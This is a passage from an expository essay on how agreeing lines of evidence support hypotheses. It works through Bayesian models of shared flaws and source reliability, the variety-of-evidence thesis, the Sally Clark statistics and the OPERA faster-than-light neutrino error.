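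Sharing an assumption is harmless if the assumption is almost certainly true. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but an error in wave optics is not a plausible explanation of their agreement. Stegenga and Menon therefore ask only that lines of evidence not share *doubtful* assumptions.

Their main claim is that even complete ontic independence does not guarantee that agreement adds support. In their example, a detective has a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The murderer left behind a blond hair and some type A blood. The methods for analysing hair and blood have nothing important in common.

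| Evidence | Suspects from La Jolla | Other suspects | Likelihood ratio for La Jolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Both | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

Either clue alone, the murderer's blond hair or type A blood, raises the credence that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. Together they lower it to 33%, because few people in La Jolla have both features, while every blond among the other suspects has type A blood. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios of 1.5, as if the clues were independent given each hypothesis, would give 2.25 and a credence of 69%.

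In their other example, two drugs each improve a patient's chance of survival but form a deadly toxin when combined. A nurse reports that the patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports that the patient is receiving the other. Either report alone makes survival more likely, but the two together make it much less likely.

One could object that hair colour and blood group are not ontically independent in the detective's case, since something links them in La Jolla. Stegenga and Menon answer that this changes the meaning of ontic independence. Whether two microscopes work by different physics does not depend on what we look at with them, but whether two clues are linked among the residents of La Jolla depends on the hypothesis, so the objector is using conditional independence instead.

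The argument is logically sound, but its practical importance is less clear. Stegenga and Menon admit that their examples are contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common in science. Both of their historical cases involve lines that shared a method, a flaw scientists already try to avoid. Using different materials is therefore still a good way to remove shared flaws. But it doesn't by itself justify multiplying the ratios, and Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters often know enough to tell when multiplying them is justified.

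### More agreement, less support

A small chance of a shared flaw can matter far more than the error rates of the separate lines. Take lines of evidence that are each positive 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Add a 1% chance, the same whether the hypothesis is true or false, of a flaw that makes every line positive. The likelihood ratio for *n* lines that are all positive is then

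(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Lines, all positive | Likelihood ratio with no flaw | Likelihood ratio with a 1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 41 |
| 3 | 729 | 67 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 36 |
| 20 | about 10¹⁹ | 13 |

Suppose each line of evidence is positive 90% of the time if a hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Three independent positive lines then have a combined likelihood ratio of 729. If there is also a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes every line positive whether or not the hypothesis is true, the ratio falls to 67. Three sound lines would all support a false hypothesis only once in a thousand times, so when all three do support one, the flaw is the reason about 91% of the time. Adding more lines can never raise the ratio above 100, because the probability that they all support a false hypothesis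 never falls below 1%.

The support also falls after the third line, for a different reason. Even when the hypothesis is true, ten sound lines will all be positive only about 35% of the time, because each misses one time in ten. The flaw makes all ten positive every time. As unanimous results accumulate, they therefore become better evidence of the flaw, and the presence of the flaw is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

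If the flaw always makes a line positive, then nine positive lines and one negative rule it out, and the ratio is 9⁸, or about 43 million. If a flawed line instead comes out negative once in a hundred times, the ratio drops to about 420, which is still more than ten times the ratio for ten positive lines.

If sound lines never missed, the ratio would climb towards 100 and stay there instead of falling. So the ceiling comes from the shared flaw alone, but the ratio falls only if the flaw also produces agreement more reliably than the truth does.

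Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. Their error rates came from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. Witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and the researchers estimated that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. The model also assumes that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect stands out from the others, and that each witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start out even, the probability of guilt peaks below 95% with three unanimous witnesses, then declines to about 52% with thirteen.

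In a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, a critic complained that the paper has no data on actual line-ups and that people were too ready to apply its mathematics to real cases. The criticism is fair, because although the 48% comes from an experiment, the 1% and the 90% are assumptions, and so is the idea that a line-up is either sound or badly biased. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that with a realistic range of biases, the result would depend heavily on how common each degree of bias is. The decline also depends on witnesses often making mistakes. Derek Abbott, who co-wrote the paper, gave an exception in a press release, *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016). If a suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, we would expect them all to agree about who the kidnapper was.

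Gunn and colleagues also apply the model to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where according to the Talmud a defendant whom all the judges found guilty went free. They take this as early recognition that unanimity can be a bad sign. But the passage they quote instead explains the rule by the court's duty to postpone sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

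Their example from computing relies less on guesswork. Cryptographic programs need large prime numbers, and a common test for primes wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should cut the chance of error to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a cosmic ray can change one bit of the program in the computer's memory so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues used Google's data on memory faults to estimate the chance of this over a month at about 1 in 4 trillion, more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate. Repeating the test more times on the same machine can't reduce this chance, but error-correcting memory can.

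Doubt about reliability weakens a case more when it affects every line of evidence than when it affects only one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an essay on probability in forensics, compares a single piece of evidence with a weight of 10 to ten independent pieces with a weight of 1 each, where weight is the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The total weights are equal. Suppose every piece would certainly turn up if the hypothesis were true, and each has its own 1% chance of being worthless and turning up anyway. The strong piece then keeps a weight of only 2, because its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100. Each weak piece keeps about 0.96, and the ten together keep 9.6. Many cases fall between one shared flaw and ten separate ones, so Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, lets independence come in degrees when a source's reliability is unknown.

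Repeated reports from one source are the extreme case of dependence, since a copy adds nothing to the original, but people do not always allow for this. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil compared agreeing articles that drew on separate primary sources with agreeing articles that all drew on one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even just after saying that separate sources made a claim more believable. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) found that people did trust separate sources more when the experiment made it clear that the sources were independent. So the mistake seems to come at least partly from not knowing where the reports originated, which readers outside the laboratory seldom know.

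### Two deaths in one family

The English solicitor Sally Clark lost two baby sons, and in 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. A study had estimated the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained sudden death of a baby, at 1 in 8,543 for a family like the Clarks, with no smoker, at least one wage earner, and a mother who was not young. At the trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow multiplied this figure by itself and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million.

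The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected to the figure because squaring is valid only if SIDS deaths occur independently within families, and nobody had given any evidence that they do. There were strong reasons to think they don't, since brothers share genes and a home. In his expert report for Clark's appeal, *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, the statistician Philip Dawid explained that a first death makes it more likely that the family has some unmeasured factor that predisposes its babies to SIDS, which raises the risk to the next child. He called independence an extreme assumption that needs a justification, though some people might defend it as the natural one when we know nothing further.

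In Bayesian terms, the two deaths were two results bearing on the hypothesis of murder, and Meadow treated them as independent if that hypothesis was false. Correcting for the higher risk of a second death after a first could change his figure greatly, although the size of the correction is in dispute. A lawyers' submission to Australia's Folbigg Inquiry reports a 2004 estimate that the risk for a second sibling is five to ten times greater, which puts the chance of two deaths between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 7 million. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that in Britain from 2000 to 2015, nearly 4 in 1,000 babies who had lost a sibling suddenly and unexpectedly died the same way, more than ten times the national rate of unexplained infant deaths. Some of those deaths turned out to have explanations, however, so the two rates are not quite comparable. According to Patient Care Online's *SIDS Recurrence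 Overestimated, Researchers Say*, earlier studies had found increases of between 1.7 and 10.1 times, but reviewers thought that flaws in the studies had mostly exaggerated them.

Even if the multiplication had been correct, the figure would not have measured the probability of guilt. Dawid showed this by applying Meadow's calculation to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2.2 billion for two murders in one family, which by the same reasoning would rule out murder. The probabilities of the two explanations have to be compared. Suppose, as Dawid did purely for illustration, that two SIDS deaths happen in 1 family in 5 million and two murders in 1 in 15 million. If these are the only possible causes, the probability of murder is 25% before we consider the medical evidence.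 Dawid's point about independence also applies to the murder figure, since a parent who has killed one child may be more likely than other parents to kill another.

The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in the younger boy's spinal fluid, which suggested a natural death. The court said in its judgment that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. It also noted that if the figure were right, a second cot death in a family would hardly ever happen, so there would be almost no point in the existing scheme to support families after a first.

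### Does agreement have any force of its own?

Robert Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, argues that the whole approach is mistaken. A convergence argument, in his sense, concludes that a claim is probably true because several procedures have all produced it. Its defenders usually require the procedures to be conditionally independent. Hudson replies that this requirement is far too easy to meet. If an experiment supports a claim and we run it again an hour later, he says, then assuming the claim is true, the outcome of the first run doesn't change the probability of the second. The second run therefore adds support, as would a third, and we could push our credence as high as it can go by repeating one mediocre experiment. Scientists can't get strong evidence this easily. And if slight variations in procedure are enough to meet the requirement, the argument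 can't explain why diverse methods are valuable.

But Hudson's reduction to absurdity considers only the case where the claim is true, and conditional independence must also hold when the claim is false. In the flaw model, if the hypothesis is true, the chance of a second positive result is 90.1% whether or not the first was positive. If it is false, a positive first result raises the chance of a second from 10.9% to 18.3%, because it makes the flaw more likely. Repeating an experiment with the same faulty equipment therefore fails the requirement, and the likelihood ratio from all the repetitions can never exceed 100. When the only errors are random, repetition meets the requirement and adds support, which is why scientists collect larger samples.

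Hudson sees part of this himself. He suggests that the trouble comes from common causes unrelated to whether the claim is true, and he considers a proposal by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann to hold those causes fixed as well. He objects that we then have to ask whether the procedures are still better than chance. We do, but investigators can try to answer that question in each case by checking the equipment or testing a sample whose composition they already know.

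He also asks why anyone would use a less reliable procedure when a more reliable one is available. In the flaw model, three runs of the good procedure give a ratio of 67, and a fourth would lower it to 65. A much weaker test, with a ratio of only 3 but no flaw in common with the good procedure, would raise it to about 200.

Another of Hudson's objections concerns an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which witnesses agree on a taxi's number plate. Salmon thought their agreement would be strong evidence even if none of them was very reliable. Hudson supposes that the driver has a trick plate that displays a false number. The witnesses still agree, because they have normal eyesight and see the same plate, but they are all wrong. This shows that agreement does not guarantee truth, but how strong the evidence is depends on how common trick plates are. If one taxi in ten thousand has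 one, the chance that the number is false after ten witnesses agree is about one in ten thousand.

Hudson recommends replacing convergence with what he calls coherence arguments, in which different procedures establish *different* properties of an object. The more properties fit together, the better we understand the object. If a fruit is sweet, white inside and crunchy, we conclude that it is an apple. Hudson stresses that these properties are not independent, since a fruit with two of them is more likely to have the third.

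That dependence is the same as the one between the newspaper and the radio report. Apples tend to have all three properties, so finding one leads us to expect the others, and each is a line of evidence for the hypothesis that the fruit is an apple. An Asian pear is also sweet, white and crunchy, so none of these properties does much to distinguish it from an apple. If someone has swapped the samples in the laboratory, all three procedures will describe the wrong fruit. Coherence therefore requires lines of evidence without shared flaws just as much as convergence does. Hudson is closer here to Whewell's idea of a hypothesis that explains different classes of facts than to a rejection of consilience.

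His account is more persuasive about what scientists should look for. A person in the sixteenth century could have believed that the sun goes round the earth because the Church taught it, because they had read the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, or because they had found fault with Copernicus. More reasons of this kind would only have added to the agreement. It was better to look for new facts about the heavens. Galileo's telescope then showed that Venus has phases like the moon's and that Jupiter has moons of its own, and these observations were much more probable if the planets circle the sun. A Bayesian would count them against the old theory, but first somebody had to look for a fact on which the two theories disagreed.

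## Does varied evidence always support a hypothesis more than repeated evidence?

Scientists who want more support for a hypothesis can look for a new kind of evidence, as Galileo did, or repeat an earlier measurement. In 2011 physicists did both to test a claim that neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock, can travel faster than light.

The claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light came from OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, which received neutrinos through the earth from the particle physics laboratory CERN, 730 kilometres away. Across more than 15,000 events, the neutrinos arrived on average 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of roughly 10 nanoseconds. CERN had made these neutrinos with bursts of protons lasting 10.5 microseconds, so the physicists could not tell which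 proton had produced which neutrino and had to match the two sets of times statistically. To rule out an error in the matching, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, up to 524 nanoseconds apart. OPERA detected about 20 clean events, each from a known pulse, and the neutrinos still seemed to outrun light. CERN announced in November 2011 that the test had confirmed the accuracy of the timing.

In the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) trace the timing error to a loose connection in the optical cable that carried GPS time signals to OPERA's master clock. The clock registered each signal about 73 nanoseconds late, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. An oscillator in the clock also ran slightly fast, which partly offset the first fault. After the physicists corrected for both, the neutrinos' lead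 shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, which is within the uncertainty. The short-pulse test changed the beam but used the same clock, so it could not have revealed either fault.

The physicists had measured the cable's delay in 2006 and 2007, by two different methods that agreed. Both measurements were probably right, but the fault began later, around August 2008. The team dated the fault using cosmic-ray particles that crossed OPERA and then LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' clocks jumped that month and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians restored the connection.

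ICARUS, a third detector in the laboratory, had meanwhile recorded seven neutrinos from the short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili et al., 2012) reported that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early on average, with a random error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0. ICARUS used the same beam and GPS link as OPERA but was a separate detector with its own calibration of the underground cable. In May 2012 OPERA took new data with better timing equipment, and *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2012) reported a lead of 0.6 nanoseconds, far smaller than the systematic error of 3.0.

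### The thesis and an early proof

Seven neutrinos in a different detector were stronger evidence than thousands in the original one. The variety-of-evidence thesis would lead us to expect this, since it claims that, other things equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that new instances of a generalisation help mainly because they differ from the old ones. Each new difference removes some incidental feature that all the earlier instances shared. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to make the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis a matter of logic, also held that both the number and the variety of instances matter.

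Some Bayesians thought that they could prove the thesis. According to Claveau, John Earman, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach treated evidence as varied to the extent that learning one item does not make the others much more probable. If a hypothesis entails both results *E*₁ and *E*₂, Bayes' theorem reduces to:

P(*H* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) = P(*H*) / [P(*E*₁) × P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)]

Suppose the prior credence in the hypothesis is 20%, and the first result, which had a probability of 50%, raises it to 40%. If the second result is nearly a copy of the first, with a probability of 95% once we know the first, the credence rises only to 42%. If the second result still has a probability of only 50%, the credence rises to 80%.

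However, hypotheses rarely entail instrument readings by themselves. The hypothesis that neutrinos travel faster than light entails an early reading only if the clock is right. The proof leaves out this assumption, which failed in the OPERA case.

### How one source can beat two

In 2002 and 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model that includes doubt about whether sources are reliable, and in this model the thesis sometimes fails. In Claveau's simplified version, a source is reliable with probability *r*. A reliable source reports positively if the hypothesis is true and negatively if it is false. An unreliable source reports positively with probability *a* whether or not the hypothesis is true, as if tossing a weighted coin for each report. To keep other things equal, every source has the same *r* and *a*, so any single positive report gives the same support.

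If the hypothesis is true, two positive reports from one source can arise because the source is reliable, or because it is unreliable and came out positive twice. If the hypothesis is false, only the latter is possible. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

One source: [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*²] / [(1 − *r*)*a*²]

With two sources, each has its own chance of being reliable, so we multiply two equal ratios:

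Two sources: ([*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [(1 − *r*)*a*])²

When *r* and *a* are both 0.5, the ratio is 5 for one source and 9 for two, as the thesis predicts. But when both are 0.1, the ratio is about 12.1 for one source and 4.5 for two. In the second case, two reports from the same source raise a prior credence of 50% to 92%, while reports from two different sources raise it to 82%.

To find where repetition wins, we require the ratio for one source to be the larger and multiply both sides by (1 − *r*)²*a*²:

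(1 − *r*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*²] > [*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*]²

The term (1 − *r*)²*a*² appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what remains by *r* gives 1 − *r* > *r* + 2(1 − *r*)*a*, and therefore:

*a* < (1 − 2*r*) / [2(1 − *r*)]

If *r* is 0.1, repeated evidence supports the hypothesis more than varied evidence whenever *a* is below about 0.44. If *r* is 0.3, *a* has to be below about 0.29. If *r* is 0.5 or more, repeated evidence never gives more support. Overall, repeated evidence gives more support in 15.3% of all combinations of *r* and *a*.

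This is because agreement between reports from the same source raises our trust in that source. An unreliable source with *a* at 0.1 gives two positive reports in a row only 1% of the time. In the example with a 50% prior, the probability that the source is reliable rises from 10% to 36% after one positive report and to 85% after two, and a reliable source is never wrong. Agreement between two different sources raises our trust less. After both report positively, the probability that at least one is reliable is only 63%.

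### When an unreliable source is biased

Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like weighted coins. He imagines an economist who wants to know whether long-lasting unemployment benefits raise unemployment in France, but whose computer holds the prices of two kinds of fish in a Rotterdam market. The correlation between the prices has nothing to do with the question, so the source is unreliable. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, if the source is unreliable, finding a positive correlation on the first calculation doesn't make finding one on the second more likely, but the computer will give the same number every time.

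The problem gets worse as agreeing reports accumulate. If *r* and *a* are both 0.1, ten positive reports from one source have a likelihood ratio of about a billion. A physicist who reasoned this way about OPERA would have become more certain of faster-than-light neutrinos with each rerun on the faulty clock. Claveau thinks physicists would have been indifferent to an exact rerun, because they already suspected a steady error that would recur.

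He therefore replaces the coin with a fixed bias. An unreliable source gives either only positive reports, with probability *a*, or only negative ones. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, because it cannot differ from the first.

| Chance that a source is reliable (*r*) | Chance that an unreliable source is positive (*a*) | Two reports, one source, random errors | Two reports, one source, fixed bias | Two reports, two sources |
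|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 12.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

The last three columns give likelihood ratios. With a fixed bias, two sources always give a higher ratio than one if there is some chance that a source is reliable. This resembles the case of a shared flaw with known probability, where agreement could not raise the ratio above a certain limit.

The thesis, however, compares more varied evidence with less varied evidence, and real sources are seldom completely separate or completely shared. ICARUS and OPERA, for example, used the same beam but different detectors. Claveau therefore adds a scale of independence from 0, where sources fully share their reliability, to 1, where their reliability is fully separate. On this scale, more independence sometimes gives less support, but only if the chance that a source is reliable is below about 18%.

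The loss can also be too small to matter when designing an experiment. Suppose *r* is 5% and *a* is 90%, so that nearly every source is bad and most bad sources give positive reports. One positive report has a likelihood ratio of 1.058. A second positive report from a slightly independent source, at 0.2 on the scale, lowers the ratio to 1.049, because it makes a positive bias in both sources more likely.

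A larger failure occurs when *r* is 1% and *a* is 10%. The ratio is then 1.7 at 0.9 on the scale and only 1.2 at full independence. But this failure depends a lot on how Claveau fills in the cases between the extremes. His formulas make the combination of a reliable first source and a positively biased second source more than four times as probable at 0.9 as at full independence. It is hard to see why sources with slightly more in common should differ in this way more often.

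### Testing a different consequence

Varied evidence can also come from testing different consequences of a hypothesis. OPERA and ICARUS both timed neutrinos, so they tested the same consequence with different instruments. ICARUS also tested a different consequence. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had argued that neutrinos travelling faster than light should lose energy by giving off photons and pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS looked for such pairs and found none. According to Antonello and colleagues, this limited any excess over the speed of light to about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported. The search did not need an accurate clock, although it relied on Cohen and Glashow's theory.

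Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, model variety in both sources and consequences. A consequence occurs with probability *p* if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability *q* if it is false, and the sources report whether it has occurred. Unreliable sources have a fixed bias, as in Claveau's earlier model. Two sources with separate reliability always give more support than a single source that reports twice. But reports on two different consequences do not always give more support than two reports on the same one.

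In one of their examples, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and a third of unreliable sources always report positively. The consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. From a prior credence of 50%, one positive report raises the credence to 79%. Asking the same source about the same consequence again leaves the credence at 79%. If the source instead reports positively on a second consequence, the credence falls to 67%.

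Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences will occur together only about 11% of the time. A source with a positive bias would report both every time, so the probability that the source has this bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and 67% after the second. Separate sources reduce this problem but don't remove it. In another example with two independent sources, two reports on the same consequence raise credence in the hypothesis to 85%, while reports on different consequences raise it to 79%.

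This kind of reversal can happen only if *p* + *q* is less than 1, which means that the consequence's occurrence is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than its absence is against it. Such consequences are common. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which tests of this kind outnumbered those of the opposite kind.

Claveau and Grenier also measured what share of the possible settings violates the thesis. Testing one consequence twice supports the hypothesis more than testing two consequences once each in 28% of settings with a shared source and 18% with separate sources. When they allowed intermediate degrees of independence, a slight increase in the variety of consequences failed to add support in more than a quarter of settings. Making the sources' reliability more independent failed to add support in up to about 12%, including some settings in which the sources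 were very probably reliable. The results for intermediate degrees come mostly from numerical searches, not proofs. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with many exceptions.

These percentages weight every setting equally, but nobody knows how common each one is in research, so they can't be read as the probability that a scientist will meet an exception. They also count a tiny loss of support the same as a large one.

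With more than two reports, we can grade variety by how evenly they are spread over the consequences, using entropy as defined in information theory. Suppose four positive reports concern two possible consequences, and each report is correct 80% of the time, with independent errors. The table compares a common consequence with a rare one. The common one occurs 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. The rare one occurs 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false.

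| Reports on each consequence | Entropy (bits) | Likelihood ratio, common consequences | Likelihood ratio, rare consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 14.6 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.81 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 13.1 | 12.1 |

For the common consequences, spreading the reports more evenly triples the support. In this set-up an even spread never gives less support if *p* + *q* is at least 1, which matches Claveau and Grenier's condition. For the rare consequences, concentrating the reports gives slightly more support, because a single report leaves considerable doubt about whether such an unlikely event has happened. This advantage disappears as reports accumulate, because the ratio cannot exceed 20 (20% divided by 1%) however many reports we collect on one rare consequence. Eight positive reports give a ratio of almost exactly 20 if they all concern one consequence, and about 215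 if they are split evenly. A researcher with a rare but informative consequence should therefore establish it firmly and then test another.

### Sources that make ordinary errors

In all these models an unreliable source carries no information. OPERA's faulty clock did carry information, because once the physicists knew the size of the error they could subtract it and use the data from 2009 to 2011. Claveau acknowledges that his model does not cover such calibration errors. The models also assume that a reliable source never makes a mistake, which is not true of any real instrument.

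Osimani and Landes drop both assumptions in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. In their model, a reliable source makes random errors, and a biased source reports positively more often than a reliable one but still responds to the truth. Two positive reports from one source support the hypothesis more than positive reports from two sources exactly when a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio for a positive report than a reliable one. The probability that a source is biased does not affect which gives more support.

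Their example is a medical trial that wrongly reports a benefit in 5% of cases where the drug is useless and detects a real benefit 80% of the time. A positive result from such a trial has a likelihood ratio of 16. A trial with a bias towards its sponsor always reports a benefit when there is one, so its ratio is higher than 16 if it reports a false benefit less than 6.25% of the time. (Osimani and Landes give the threshold as 21%, but they divide the 20% of missed benefits by 95%, where the error rates they state call for 5% divided by 80%.)

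Suppose a research group has an even chance of being biased, and biased groups report a false benefit 30% of the time. Two positive trials then have a likelihood ratio of about 18 if they come from one group and about 26 if they come from two. If biased groups report a false benefit only 5% of the time, the ratios are 328 for one group and 324 for two. With these error rates for honest trials, the ratio for one group can never exceed the ratio for two by more than about 1%, whatever the biased groups are like. Choosing varied evidence when repeated evidence would have been better therefore loses almost no support for the hypothesis, but the opposite mistake can lose a lot.

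This supports a conclusion in Osimani and Landes's full article, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023). They find that the variety-of-evidence thesis fails in a much smaller area of the parameter space than in earlier models, and holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. They also criticise the Bovens–Hartmann model because in it a series of agreeing reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true, however long it gets.

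### When credence is a range

All the calculations so far assume that a person can put an exact number on each credence. But someone may be able to say only that a hypothesis has a probability between 1% and 10%, which is an imprecise probability. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities*, point out that the thesis then splits into two claims, that varied evidence raises the credence more than repeated evidence does and that it reduces uncertainty more. They find that both claims fail, in different circumstances and for different reasons, and that nobody could have predicted the reasons without doing the mathematics.

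A simple example, separate from their models, shows that varied evidence can raise credence more than repeated evidence but leave a wider range. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 9 for evidence from two sources and 5 for evidence from one, and the prior credence is between 1% and 10%. Two sources move the range to between 8% and 50%, and one source moves it to between 5% and 36%. Which is better depends on whether the researcher wants the strongest support or the narrowest estimate.

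### What to check before choosing variety

A researcher should first consider how the present source could be wrong and whether the error would change from one run to the next. Repetition is a good test for errors that would change. In the Bovens–Hartmann model with *r* and *a* at 0.1 and an even prior, a source that has given one positive report has a 58% chance of giving a negative one next time, which would prove it unreliable. A rerun cannot reveal a steady error such as OPERA's loose connection.

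The new source must also be free of the error the researcher fears. ICARUS was useful because it did its own calibration of the underground cable. But if the fault had been in the GPS link it shared with OPERA, ICARUS would probably have found faster-than-light neutrinos too.

The thesis is about sources of equal strength, so the researcher also needs to know how strong a new source is. Before OPERA, the American experiment MINOS had measured neutrinos travelling 51 parts per million faster than light, with an uncertainty of 29. If the errors are normally distributed, this result is about three times as probable on OPERA's claimed speed as on the speed of light. MINOS therefore weakly favoured the false hypothesis, even though it was separate from OPERA. The seven neutrinos in ICARUS, on the same assumption about errors, favoured the speed of light by several million to one. An ordinary GPS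 receiver, accurate to about 100 nanoseconds, could not have settled the matter even if it was completely independent. When the new evidence concerns a different consequence, the researcher also needs to know how often that consequence occurs if the hypothesis is true.

Finally, all these models compare support after both reports are positive, but a researcher has to choose the next experiment before knowing the result. Suppose that sources have a fixed bias, with *r* and *a* both at 50%, and that one positive report has raised the credence from 50% to 75%. Repeating the measurement is certain to give the same report and leave the credence at 75%. A second source has a 62.5% chance of agreeing, which would raise the credence to 90%, and a 37.5% chance of disagreeing, which would return it to 50%. OPERA's claim collapsed partly because ICARUS, unlike an identical rerun, could give a different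 result.

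## Do different methods help by ruling out rival explanations?

ICARUS could overturn OPERA's result because it did not share the fault that had produced that result. On the eliminative view, evidence is varied when it can rule out rival explanations in this way. A new method adds a lot of support for a hypothesis if it would probably have given a different result had one of the surviving rivals been true. Variety is relative to a set of rivals. Readings from two thermometers of different makes are varied evidence if we suspect that one make reads high, but not if we suspect that the sun was shining on both.

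### Horwich's version and Wayne's objection

Paul Horwich gave a Bayesian version of this view in *Probability and Evidence* (1982). His standard example is drawing a line through points on a graph. If the points are bunched together, a straight line may fit them well, but so will many gentle curves. Points spread along the whole line exclude most of those curves. The spread-out points support the line more strongly because the rival curves make them less probable.

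Wayne, in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence* (1995), took Horwich to mean that one body of evidence is more diverse than another if every rival gives it a lower probability. He then produced a counterexample:

| Hypothesis | Prior credence | Probability of the diverse evidence | Probability of the similar evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under test | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Rival A | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Rival B | 60% | 40% | 60% |

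Both rival hypotheses make the diverse evidence less probable than the similar evidence. Yet the diverse evidence lowers the credence in the tested hypothesis from 20% to 11%, while the similar evidence raises it slightly, to 20.7%.

Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, replies that Wayne's example is unfair to Horwich. Horwich's graphs assume that the hypothesis under test fits both sets of points equally well, but in Wayne's example it fits the diverse evidence worse than its rivals do, so the diverse evidence counts against it. If the hypothesis gave the diverse evidence a probability of 60%, as it does the similar evidence, the credence would rise to 27%. Fitelson proves that when the fit is equal, the more diverse evidence always gives more support, because its likelihood ratio has the same numerator and a smaller denominator. Requiring only that both bodies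 of evidence support the hypothesis is not enough. If we change the 20% in the table to 41%, both do, but the similar evidence still gives slightly more support.

Fitelson's theorem applies to evidence that the rival hypotheses make improbable, and evidence that looks varied does not always meet that condition. If the hypothesis under test is a complicated curve and its rival is a straight line, widely spaced points might all fall where the two cross, so both would fit them. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, found a similar problem when the hypothesis under test is the simplest one available. In one of his cases, several hypotheses assign probabilities to a quantity between 0 and 3. The less varied evidence places the quantity between 0 and 0.1, and the more varied evidence places it in a wider interval, from about 0.86 to 1. The simplest hypothesis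 gives each interval a probability of 6.6%. One rival gives the wider interval 6.1% but the narrow one only 0.3%, because it makes values near zero improbable. The less varied evidence therefore favors the simplest hypothesis over this rival by a likelihood ratio of 20, compared with about 1.1 for the more varied evidence.

We could save the variety-of-evidence thesis by counting the narrow interval as the varied evidence here, because the rival makes it improbable. But "varied" would then just mean "improbable if the rivals are true". The practical advice would be to look for evidence that the rivals make improbable, whether or not it looks varied.

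### Eliminating rivals one at a time

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) applies the idea to robustness, the persistence of a result across different methods, models or assumptions. His main case is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown noticed in pollen grains in 1827. Brown first suspected that the grains' unusual size and shape caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. To test whether a vital force was responsible, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained the motion by the movement of the liquid's molecules, and the physicist Jean Perrin argued from the whole series of experiments that the cause must lie in the liquid.

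The philosopher William Wimsatt had explained the value of robustness by the independence of the methods. If each of *n* methods has a chance *p* of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them mislead us is *p*ⁿ. Schupbach objects that Brown's experiments were not independent in this way. The pollen and the minerals sat in the same water under the same conditions, so anything wrong with one experiment was probably wrong with the other. The mineral experiment was valuable because it used inorganic particles, changing the one thing that mattered to the vital-force hypothesis.

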